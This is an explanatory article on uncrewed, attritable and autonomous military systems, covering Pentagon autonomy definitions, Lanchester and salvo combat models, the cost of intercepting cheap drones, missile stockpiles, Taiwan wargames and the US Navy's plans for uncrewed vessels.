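# Uncrewed and attritable autonomous systems in naval and military forces, and human responsibility for their use

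## What uncrewed, attritable and autonomous mean

Uncrewed systems are military aircraft, boats, undersea vehicles and ground vehicles with nobody aboard. Either a person steers them from a distance or their own software does. American forces have used the word drone since the mid-1930s, and for decades most drones were practice targets or reconnaissance aircraft. In the 2020s, especially in the war between Russia and Ukraine, cheap drones became an everyday means of attack, and armed forces elsewhere began to order them by the thousand. The Pentagon has asked for $54 billion to expand autonomous drone warfare, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a US defence magazine.

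An uncrewed system has no people aboard. A system is attritable if a commander will accept losing it, and autonomous if it performs at least some tasks without a person's input. Officials often use the words together. The Pentagon, for example, described the first purchases under Replicator, its 2023 drone programme, as "all-domain attritable autonomous" systems. Attritable systems are always uncrewed, since nobody applies the word to a vehicle with people in it, but otherwise a system can have any one of these properties without the others. *Attritable aircraft* (European Security & Defence, 2021) points out that some uncrewed aircraft are large, sophisticated and expensive, and so not attritable.

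The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress on categories of drone, quotes the Pentagon's definition of an unmanned aircraft as one that carries no human operator and can fly with or without remote control. An uncrewed aircraft may or may not be autonomous under this definition. The Pentagon also distinguishes the aircraft from the system, which includes the equipment, the network and the people who control the aircraft. An uncrewed system therefore includes a crew, connected to the aircraft by radio or satellite.

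| Example | People aboard | Who or what steers | Who or what selects the target | Attitude to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack boat under remote control | None | A distant operator | The operator | Expendable or attritable, depending on the design |
| Fire-and-forget missile | None | The missile, after launch | A person, before launch | Expendable |
| Large self-navigating prototype ship | None | Its software | No target: it carries no weapon | Too costly to lose |
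| Destroyer with an automatic close-in gun | About 300 | The crew | The gun's software, while a sailor watches | Unacceptable |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | None | Its software | Its software | Expendable |

### Autonomy in steering and autonomy in shooting

A vehicle can be autonomous in one function and not in another. In July 2025 the US Navy invited proposals for a family of large uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), the Modular Attack Surface Craft. In the text reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), the Navy asks for vessels that avoid collisions by themselves, obey the international rules of the road at sea, and safely continue a mission after losing contact with the control station. These requirements all concern navigation. Whether such a vessel may choose its own targets is a separate decision, and a ship that can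 cross an ocean alone may still need a person to select every target.

The opposite arrangement, in which people navigate and target selection is automatic, is older. Sailors steer a destroyer, but its last-resort gun against incoming missiles, such as the American Phalanx, can detect, track and fire without a human command, because an approaching missile leaves only seconds to respond. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, automates both navigation and target selection. It patrols an area and dives on the radars it detects there.

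US policy classifies weapons by the second function, not the first. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, sets out this policy and replaced a 2012 version. It defines three categories, one of which is a subset of another.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. Fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous because a person selects the target, even though the missile then guides itself there.

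An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Harpy is an example because the person who launches it chooses an area and a kind of target, and the weapon selects the particular radar to attack. Operator-supervised systems are a subset of autonomous systems, designed so that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx is an example when a sailor supervises it.

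Journalists and diplomats more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The directive contains none of these phrases, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), on US policy towards lethal autonomous weapons, matches them to the directive's categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous, "on the loop" to operator-supervised, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The step from the first to the second is the larger one, although the phrases make the steps look even, because the choice of target passes from a person to software. A supervisor "on the loop" has a veto, but its usefulness depends on how much time and information the supervisor has.

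The meaning of "specific target group" in the Pentagon's definitions matters for large fleets. The Pentagon gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft, tank formation or flotilla, and it expressly excludes a general class such as one model of tank. The boundary between the two is vague. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets in any useful sense. The hardware is the same as it was at launch, but with every minute of flight the operator's choice corresponds less closely to what is on the ground.

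A weapon's category can depend as much on how people use it as on how engineers built it. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous only if its users follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will have only the selected targets in view when it switches on. If they fired the same missile into a crowded strait without following those procedures, it would choose a target from whatever it found there. Under the Pentagon's approval rules, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, even if its operators intend to use only the semi-autonomous mode.

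People misread this policy as either looser or stricter than it is. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups suspected the department of stockpiling killer robots, while many inside it believed that the rules banned autonomous weapons. The policy does not ban them but requires a review, with some exemptions. It excludes mines and all unarmed platforms, among other things. A photo caption in Klare (2023), an article for the Arms Control Association, describes the Navy's prototype ship Sea Hunter as one of the autonomous weapons under test. Under the Pentagon's definitions, an unarmed ship is not a weapon system, even if it steers itself, but it would become one if someone bolted a missile container to its deck.

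These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum directed an update of the procedures under the directive. A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried update and asked what would protect human judgment if the new rules sped up fielding or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026).

### What "attritable" commits a commander to

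"Attritable" comes from attrition, the wearing down of a force by losses. The adjective spread in the mid-2010s with an Air Force Research Laboratory project, the Low-Cost Attritable Strike Demonstration, and its exact meaning has shifted since, according to The War Zone's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative*. The Air Force describes an attritable aircraft as one that is routinely reused but costs little enough for a commander to tolerate putting it at risk. Reuse distinguishes it from an expendable system such as a missile, whose loss is planned. DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), a Pentagon-sponsored survey, describes a spectrum with expendable systems at one end and crewed aircraft, which are meant to return, at the other.

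Officials have tried to define "attritable" by price, with little success. In 2020 the Air Force suggested $2 million to $20 million per aircraft. In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a $10 million cap for attritable drones meant to fly beside crewed fighters, but the Air Force objected to cost targets and the enacted law omitted the cap. The Army applies the word to its Launched Effects, small drones that other aircraft release in flight, which cost about $501,000 each, roughly one-fortieth of the Air Force's upper figure. The House Armed Services Committee called the Pentagon's definition ambiguous and asked each service to define the term in dollars per unit.

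Current prices vary widely. LUCAS, a US one-way attack drone (it destroys itself in striking its target), costs about $35,000. The US Navy's medium uncrewed surface vessel (USV) costs about $40 million, and an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, the Navy's standard crewed surface warship, costs roughly $2.5 billion. One destroyer costs about as much as 62 medium USVs or 71,000 LUCAS drones, and one medium USV costs as much as more than 1,100 of the drones.

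Nobody calls the destroyer attritable, and LUCAS is, strictly speaking, expendable rather than attritable, so the argument is about the medium USV. The case for calling it attritable is that it carries no sailors and costs under 2 per cent of the price of a destroyer, so an admiral would readily risk it first. However, its $40 million price is twice the top of the Air Force's old range and four times the House's proposed cap. These price comparisons settle less than they seem to, because by wartime the money has already been spent. A commander then has to consider how many vessels remain, how soon others will arrive, and what was lost with the one that sank.

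The effect of losing a system depends partly on how many the force has. The Navy's plans suggest that it may want several dozen Modular Attack Surface Craft. Ten losses would remove a quarter of a fleet of 40, but only 0.1 per cent of a stock of 10,000 LUCAS drones. Replacement time also matters. In 2020 the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, estimated that an attritable aircraft would take weeks to manufacture, compared with 18 months for a crewed combat aircraft. The Navy hoped to have its first new surface craft within 18 months of a contract.

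How much a loss matters also depends on the cargo. According to press reports, the craft is expected to carry a containerised launcher with four missile cells, and the baseline design has room for two containers. Sinking a loaded vessel could therefore destroy up to eight long-range missiles. Losing the same hull on picket duty, with a radar and no missiles, would be a much smaller loss. A wreck can also be more useful to an enemy than a clean sinking. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the loss of a machine includes the sensors, software and mission data that an adversary may recover and study.

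The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* applies this reasoning, ranking uncrewed aircraft as disposable, attritable or survivable according to their value to defence, which it measures as part financial cost and part "exploitation cost". An attritable aircraft should survive its mission, but losing it would not change how the force fights, whereas losing a survivable one would. By that test the medium USV is attritable only with a deep stock, a working production line and a modest payload. It would not meet those conditions early in a war, with a few dozen hulls in service and missiles aboard. "Affordable" would be more accurate, and the US Air Force has also moved towards that term. One of its officers, speaking of its planned drone wingmen, called it a misconception that they were attritable and said that the point was "affordable mass", meaning numbers large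 enough to matter at a bearable price.

### From a few prototypes to thousands

Force design is the choice of how many platforms of each kind a military should own and how they should fight together. The prices above show how many of one platform could be bought for the price of another, but the platforms are poor substitutes for one another. A destroyer can escort a convoy, which 70,000 one-way drones cannot do, but it cannot be in 62 places at once. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from a NATO-linked centre for air power, recommends a "high-low mix" of a few highly capable crewed platforms working alongside many affordable ones.

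General David Berger, who launched the Force Design 2030 reorganisation as head of the US Marine Corps, explained the appeal of robotics at a panel recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). He had concluded that America's technical lead was shrinking and that China could build faster, and he saw robotics as a way to be "bigger than you are" and cover more ground, with people still in the force. This thinking has already changed the Navy's long-range goals. The Congressional Research Service notes that they now give separate figures for crewed ships, large USVs and large uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs).

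The first American vessels in this line were few and expensive. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched Sea Hunter in 2016 to follow submarines across open sea for months at a time without a crew. A second vessel, Seahawk, reached the Navy's programme office in 2021. The Strategic Capabilities Office, another Pentagon development body, ran a separate project named Ghost Fleet Overlord, which produced four large vessels, ended with a demonstration in December 2021 and handed its ships to the Navy. The office had invested about $370 million over three years. That is more than $90 million a vessel, but the sum also covered control software and other technology, so the average overstates the cost of a hull. These ships were built to learn whether a vessel could run itself, and they were too expensive to risk lightly.

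The prototypes had tested whether one machine could operate without a crew aboard. Replicator's planners assumed that it could and aimed for quantity. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, promised to field thousands of attritable, autonomous systems within two years. They would be used in the air, on land and at sea, singly or in swarms that coordinate among themselves. Hicks had approved the revised directive on autonomous weapons seven months earlier.

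Large numbers also make oversight difficult. In its 2025 solicitation, the Navy asks for an interface through which a single station can control several USVs at once, and the Royal Air Force expects each remote commander to direct a growing number of aircraft, so the number of machines grows much faster than the number of people supervising them. Those people depend on communication links that an enemy will attack. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the ordinary causes of weapon failure. If the link fails, a remotely controlled boat is useless or lost, and a semi-autonomous weapon can pursue only targets that someone has already selected, but an autonomous weapon can keep selecting targets. Jamming therefore gives commanders a reason to hand target selection to software where they are least able to see what it selects or to stop it.

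## Why many cheap platforms might beat a few expensive ones

A force that buys many cheap platforms instead of a few expensive ones gets more machines, but each one is less capable. Whether this makes the force stronger depends on how much each extra platform adds to its total strength. Naval officers and engineers have studied that question mathematically since 1902. In their results, numbers count for more than individual quality, sometimes much more, but those results depend on conditions that a fleet of cheap drones may not meet.

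### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave the best-known answer in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose Red has R units and Green has G. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red units an hour, so Green loses rR units an hour and Red loses gG. In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) divides one rate by the other, integrates, and finds that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, only Green can be wiped out. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because each extra unit both adds fire and gives the enemy another target.

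In MacKay's example, Red has twice as many units as Green, but each Green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 against Green's 3, so Red wins with half its units left. Green would need units four times as effective as Red's to draw. But if Green fights the two halves of Red's force one after the other, it wins both fights and keeps nearly 60 per cent of its units.

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, recounts that Lieutenant J. V. Chase of the US Navy derived this result before Lanchester, in 1902, for war games at the Naval War College. Chase asked whether a navy should turn a given amount of guns, armour and steel into one ship or two. To match the pair, the single ship would need twice the attacking strength and twice the defensive strength of each. Chase doubted that designers could double the defence, since a bigger ship is easier to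 hit.

A RAND simulation of an air war over Taiwan, described in The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, gives a more recent case. American and Taiwanese fighters were on average 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones, yet China won many of the runs. Its missile attacks on air bases allowed it to fly 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day, and the square of 3.7 is almost 14, well above 4.7.

The square law holds only if every unit can find and shoot at the enemy, and switches to a new target as soon as the old one is out of action. If the two sides fire blindly into an area, a side's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers. MacKay also describes a small, superior force facing a crowd. The small force finds targets everywhere, while most of the crowd cannot bring its weapons to bear, so the advantage of numbers shrinks, at least early in the battle. Cheap drones with short-range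 sensors could be in the crowd's position against a destroyer with a powerful radar.

Real battles support the law only weakly. Analysts found that Lanchester's equations fit the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes poorly. One analysis of many battles, which MacKay cites, implies that strength grew with roughly the 0.7 power of numbers, so quality mattered more than quantity. Hughes replies that defenders on land use terrain and fortifications, which the equations leave out, and that the open sea offers neither. That is a fair defence of the law for battleships with guns, but missiles raise a different problem.

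### Hughes's salvo model

Guns wear a fleet down shot by shot. Anti-ship missiles arrive together, a few hits can disable a ship, and the target can shoot some of them down first. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, therefore replaced the continuous exchange of fire with a single pulse:

Ships lost = (attackers × accurate missiles each − defenders × missiles each can stop) ÷ hits needed per ship

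Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the size of the fleet. A "lost" ship in this model is out of action, and Hughes estimates that sinking it would take two to four times as much ordnance. The model assumes that hits are spread evenly over the targets and that the defence is perfect until its capacity runs out and useless after that.

In a hypothetical attack, sixteen small vessels each fire two missiles at four large ships. Each ship can stop six missiles, and two hits disable it. The ships stop 24 of the 32 missiles, and the remaining eight are exactly enough to disable all four. If each ship could stop seven, four missiles would get through and disable two ships. If each could stop eight, none would get through. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attackers.

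| Small vessels that fire | Missiles fired | Large ships lost if each stops 6 | If each stops 7 | If each stops 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 18 | 36 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If each defending ship can stop six missiles, twelve attacking vessels do no damage, but sixteen destroy the fleet. No planner knows the enemy's defences to within one missile per ship, so an admiral who sends sixteen vessels could reasonably expect anything from total success to no result.

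Suppose the large ships can also fire eight missiles each, and the small vessels can stop none and sink at the first hit. If both sides launch before either salvo lands, 32 missiles hit sixteen vessels, twice as many as needed to sink them, and both fleets are put out of action. If either side strikes first, it puts the whole opposing fleet out of action and loses nothing. A first strike that falls slightly short is dangerous for the attacker. If the small vessels strike first but each large ship stops seven missiles, two large ships survive, and their sixteen missiles are enough to sink every small vessel.

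Hughes calls this condition instability, and finds that it grows as a force's striking power outgrows its ability to survive. He saw a milder form of it in the Pacific carrier battles of 1942, when one carrier's aircraft could on average put one enemy carrier out of action. Three carriers exchanging attacks with two would win but lose two of their own, whereas under the gunfire equations they would lose only about three-quarters of one. Salvoes therefore reduce the advantage that the larger force has under Lanchester's law, and favour whichever side finds the other first.

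Having more ships still helped more consistently than any other quality Hughes examined. To match a fleet with twice as many ships, each opposing ship needs twice the striking power, defensive power and resistance to hits. More ships also spread the risk. In the example, each hit on the small vessels removes a sixteenth of their firepower, compared with an average of an eighth for the large ships.

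But the small vessels have no defences. Sixteen accurate missiles destroy them all, whereas the four large ships can take 31 before the last is out of action. The attackers would need 32 small vessels instead of sixteen to absorb as much fire as the large ships. At the price of the US Navy's medium USV, 32 would cost about $1.3 billion, roughly half as much as one destroyer, so the small fleet is still much cheaper on hull prices alone.

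Hughes suggested that a navy try a mix of two classes of ship rather than buy only small ones. The more numerous class would take the most exposed positions, and the fleet could lose some of those ships without critical consequences. His model for this class was the destroyer of the 1930s, which carried a full crew. The present argument for uncrewed vessels is largely that they could do the same job without a crew.

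### Arriving together

The sixteen vessels win only if their missiles arrive at the same time. If they attacked in two groups of eight, and the large ships could restore their defences between attacks, each group would fire 16 missiles at ships able to stop 24, and none would hit.

Cowden, a retired Navy captain, works through this problem for crewed ships in *Distributed Maritime Operations*, named after the US Navy's concept of spreading weapons and sensors over more ships and aircraft. In the example, each side has six 8,000-ton ships with eight missiles apiece. Each ship can stop six missiles and is out of action after 2.64 hits. If the two fleets fire at the same time, each loses the equivalent of 4.55 ships.

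If one fleet divides and the enemy catches half of it alone, that half faces enough missiles to disable eleven ships, but has only three. Its own 24 missiles cannot get past defences that can stop 36. Dividing the fleet helps only when the enemy fires everything at the half it has found and both halves shoot back together. Cowden credits that result to good scouting rather than dispersal, and asks who would volunteer to serve in the half that draws the fire. Uncrewed vessels are an obvious choice for that role. They would not make it easier to coordinate the two halves' fire, and could make it harder, because every additional vessel needs a firing time, a target and a link that the enemy may jam. Small defensive improvements also matter in this calculation, since a fleet's losses would halve if each of its ships could decoy one more missile.

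These equations are more useful for comparing fleets than for predicting battles. Hughes reports that his student Thomas Beall applied the models to fourteen battles of the two world wars. They reproduced the results fairly well, but only when Beall supplied the hit rates and timings that historians already knew. Another student, Jeffrey Cares, compared the salvo equations with 275 battles in a naval wargame. The results differed mainly because ships fired at the same targets and hits bunched on a few of them, which is likely to be a problem for any large group of loosely coordinated vessels. When the Center for Maritime Strategy, a naval think tank, discussed the operation in the Red Sea, it noted that nobody had yet attempted a mass missile salvo against a naval force. The equations therefore could not yet be checked against a modern battle.

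Sharp thresholds also appear in two recent computer models of fighting swarms, which suggests that they don't come only from Hughes's assumption that defences are perfect until they fail. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), fifty attackers try to destroy one valuable target guarded by one to seventy defenders. As the number of defenders rises, the defence changes abruptly from failure to success, at a number that depends on how the model treats losses. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a threshold for the range of the defenders' weapons. When their range is below it, the attacking swarm fights as if it were 10 to 100 times larger, even though the formulas for weapon effects contain no sudden jumps. Both results come from particular simulated scenarios, so they are little help in predicting where the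 threshold would lie in a real fight.

### The price of stopping a drone

The equations above include missiles and ships but not money. The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker spends on an attack, divided by what the defender spends to stop it or loses to it. A ratio below one means the attack costs the attacker less than it costs the defender.

The standard example is the Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia also builds. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) puts its price at $20,000 to $50,000. A current Patriot interceptor, an American missile, costs $3.9 million according to Small Wars Journal, so a defender who fires one at each drone spends $78 to $195 for every dollar the attacker spends. THAAD, a larger American interceptor for ballistic missiles, costs $12 million to $15 million a shot, according to an investment strategist quoted in Fortune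 (2026). American fighters have also used guided rockets that cost $20,000 to $30,000, according to NE Herald's *$20,000 Iranian drones are testing $4 million US Patriots*, though the flying time adds a good deal to the cost. Ukrainian interceptor drones are the cheapest of these options, at $1,000 each according to *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026).

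| Weapon used to stop one Shahed | Price per shot | Defender's spending per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD interceptor | $12–15 million | $240–750 |
| Patriot interceptor | $3.9 million | $78–195 |
| Guided rocket from a fighter | $20,000–30,000 | $0.40–1.50, plus flying costs |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | About $1,000 | $0.02–0.05 |

The table assumes one shot per drone and no misses. Even so, the choice of interceptor changes the cost-exchange ratio by a factor of more than 10,000, so a ratio applies to a particular defence at a particular time, not to cheap drones in general.

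Comparing dollar prices can also mislead. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that exchange rates distort any comparison between an Iranian drone with few imported parts and an American missile. It proposes comparing the drone's cost with that of other goods manufactured in Iran, which would better show what Iran gives up to build it.

### Stocks and production rates

A military cannot replace interceptors faster than factories build them, however much money it has. The United States had 2,330 of the current Patriot interceptors before its 2026 war with Iran. By late July, less than six months into the war, it had between 759 and 827 left, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Korte (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. The manufacturer delivered a record 620 in 2025, according to The News. At that rate, replacing the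 roughly 1,500 used would take about two and a half years, even if every new one went to American forces. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that replacing Patriot and THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles will take three years or more.

Russia's drone factory at Alabuga reports making 18,540 to 24,460 drones a year, according to figures in Phenomenal World. That is at least 30 drones for every Patriot interceptor delivered in the record year. Even a defender with unlimited funds would run out of Patriot interceptors if it fired them at drones.

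Cheap drones only partly explain the interceptor shortage. Korte writes that the United States and its partners used Patriot and THAAD mainly against Iranian ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop by other means. But each Patriot fired at a Shahed drone leaves one fewer for the next ballistic missile, so an attacker can gain even if every drone is shot down. Commanders who understand this will hold back the expensive interceptors and accept more risk from drones.

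### What simple comparisons omit

The hull is only part of the price of an armed vessel. If the eight missiles that a medium USV may carry each cost as much as a Patriot interceptor, they would add $31 million to the $40 million hull. Supply is a tighter limit than price here too. The defence news site TWZ (The War Zone) cites a CSIS estimate that American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the Iran war, while factories had recently made fewer than 200 a year. Existing agreements would raise output above 1,000 a year. At the old rate, a year's production would arm the sixteen vessels in the example about six times. Buying more hulls would not help, since they would draw on the same stock of missiles.

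A cheap one-way drone avoids this problem because it is its own missile, but a weak and slow one. Reed puts the Shahed's warhead at 40 to 90 kilograms, compared with about 227 kilograms for the anti-ship missile in Cowden's calculation. The Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so it needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, and a warship at 20 knots would move about 200 kilometres in that time. The drone can hit a fixed building, but to hit the ship it needs a good sensor of its own or up-to-date information on the ship's position from another source, and either costs money.

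Uncrewed forces also need bases, transport, mechanics and people to plan their missions. As a rough guide, MacKay's equations imply that if each fighting unit's effectiveness rises in proportion to the support behind it, the strongest force puts half its units into support roles. Real forces differ, but a navy that spent its whole budget on hulls would be weaker than its number of hulls would imply.

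Whether an interceptor is worth its price also depends on the value of what it protects. If a drone has an even chance of hitting its target when nobody stops it, a $3.9 million interceptor that never misses is worth firing when the target is worth more than $7.8 million. Most warships, power stations and air defence radars are worth far more than that. The United States has received only thirteen THAAD radars, according to Small Wars Journal, so protecting one would justify firing many Patriots. A drone heading for an empty warehouse would not justify firing even one.

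### Defence gets cheap too

Large numbers of cheap drones may help the defender more than the attacker if a $1,000 interceptor can stop a $35,000 Shahed. Ukraine's interceptors had a reported success rate of about 70 per cent against Shaheds in February 2026. If that means seven hits in every ten launches, each kill costs about $1,430, a small fraction of a Shahed's price. Ukraine's interception rate for all Russian air attacks rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). The number getting through therefore fell by roughly half, from 198 to 100 in every thousand.

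Russia responded with jet-powered drones. They fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour, a Ukrainian member of parliament says in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*. That is more than three times the speed of the original Shahed. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the mobile gun crews guarding Ukrainian cities may now have as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute. Stopping one jet drone costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*.

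Ukraine's interception rate has since largely recovered. Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) put the rate against jet drones at 55 per cent in late September 2026. *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, reports that the Ukrainian Air Force announced a record 84 per cent days later, a figure that includes jammed drones. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that some units were claiming around 80 per cent by late October. These figures all come from one side in the war and do not all count the same thing, but they point to a quick recovery. The recovery depends partly on American satellite services, and recent restrictions on them showed how much. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to Ukraine's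 president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

Cheap interceptors weaken the argument that drones will bankrupt any defender. They do much less to support the case for a few expensive platforms, because the interceptor is itself a cheap, mass-produced drone. Even when interceptors are cheap, the attacker can send everything at one city or one ship, while the defender needs interceptors, sensors and crews near every place worth attacking.

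### The Pacific and its wargames

Ukraine uses its drones mostly over land and across a front line. American planners are preparing for a possible war around Taiwan, far from most American bases. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examined whether drones would be as useful there. It compiled data on military drone sales from 1995 to 2023, studied the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and then used a tabletop exercise to explore a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

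A CNAS report concluded that China was better placed to use drones in a war over Taiwan than either the United States or Taiwan, because it had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap drones and a short distance to cover. American drones would need long range and endurance, which would make them more expensive than those used in Ukraine. The report recommends "good enough" long-range models, a smaller number of stealthy ones, and autonomous one-way attack drones to overwhelm the air defences of an invasion fleet. It also suggests the United States consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war, since delivering them under fire would be very hard. China would notice, and CNAS warns that Washington would have to weigh the military benefit against the geostrategic risk.

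CNAS used the exercise to develop new ways of fighting, so it is better evidence of what drones might do than of how often they would succeed. Earlier games produced more optimistic results. TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that simulations by the US Air Force and outside organisations found swarms of cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones decisive in defending Taiwan. CNAS describes a related RAND study from 2020, in which hundreds of such drones find the invasion fleet and guide long-range American missiles to it. That plan relies on expensive missiles to do most of the sinking, so it supports a mixed force more than a cheap one.

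CSIS ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios but lost large numbers of ships and aircraft, and long-range precision weapons ran out quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The wargame tested the need for mass more than the performance of drones. A fleet that expects such losses has good reason to want platforms it can replace, but the shortage of weapons is an equally good reason to buy missiles first.

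China can also build in quantity. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) finds that the Chinese military could launch swarms from land, sea or air against ships, and that its researchers read American defence publications to find weaknesses in US drones. In *Countering the Swarm* (2026), Pettyjohn and Campbell expect drones to be an unavoidable threat to American forces in any future conflict. CNAS warns that the United States is betting on out-innovating China, and points out that Ukraine repeatedly invented new ways to use drones, but Russia then copied them and built more.

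## How a navy fits uncrewed vessels into its fleet

A navy that buys uncrewed vessels has to decide what they will do alongside its crewed ships. That depends largely on their size, because a bigger hull can carry more fuel and a heavier load, and it copes better with waves.

### Small boats, large vessels and undersea vehicles

The smallest USVs are speedboats and craft resembling jet skis. A crewed ship or a shore base can launch them in numbers to patrol a strait or attack a larger ship, but few carry enough fuel to cross an ocean. A draft of the 2027 US defence bill would require the Navy to plan how to buy, maintain and use boats of up to 50 feet (15 metres) that weigh less than 50 tonnes, according to Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reports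 that the Navy used one such boat, a Corsair, to rescue a helicopter's pilot and gunner in the Strait of Hormuz in the summer of 2026.

Medium and large USVs leave from the pier like any other ship and do jobs that a crewed ship might otherwise do. Until 2025 the US Navy planned two kinds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Large USV would carry extra missiles for crewed warships, and the Medium USV would carry radars or other sensors. The Navy now uses "medium" for almost the whole range of sizes. Its prototype Seahawk displaces about 147 tonnes, but the latest requirements for medium vessels allow up to 5,000 tonnes, according to Harper (2026), in *Navy prepares to add new sea drones and vendors to online marketplace*. That is roughly half the displacement of a destroyer.

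Small UUVs operate from ships and submarines. Acting Navy secretary Hung Cao said in October 2026 that the Navy had used them to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The vehicles kept minehunting ships and their crews out of range of Iranian attack, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). The Navy has had more trouble with the Orca, a very large UUV. *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (O'Rourke, 2023) lists planned purchases at $113 million to $118 million each, nearly three times the price of a medium USV. By 2025, delays had made it doubtful that the Orca would ever become a regular programme, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*.

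### Distributed Maritime Operations

The US Navy wants medium and large USVs mainly because of Distributed Maritime Operations, its concept for fighting an enemy, above all China, that can find and hit surface ships with long-range missiles. The Navy summarizes the concept as "dispersing the fleet while concentrating effects". Ships spread out so that the enemy has to search a larger area. The Navy also divides its sensors and missiles among more vessels, so that it loses a smaller share of them when a ship sinks. Communication links let the scattered ships fire at the same target.

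Uncrewed vessels make it cheaper to spread missiles across more ships. An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has up to 96 missile cells. Twelve medium USVs, each carrying two four-cell launchers, would have the same number. The twelve hulls would cost about $480 million, less than a fifth of the destroyer's price, although launchers and missiles are extra. An enemy who sank one USV would remove eight cells rather than all 96. But the destroyer also has a powerful radar, sonar, helicopters and its own defences, while the USVs would depend on other ships and aircraft to protect them and find their targets.

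Uncrewed vessels would also depend on the network and on the supply of missiles. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the concept accounts for enemy attacks on communications, and whether a shortage of long-range weapons will limit it for the next five to ten years.

In *Executing distributed operations in an increasingly contested maritime environment*, Filipoff (2024) argues more broadly that people across the Navy interpret the concept differently and that it is too vague to guide what the service develops. The Navy's statements about USVs support his argument. In 2025 it said its new vessels would first carry equipment for surveillance, targeting and information operations, but in October 2026 Cao described a USV as a way of "having more guns out there".

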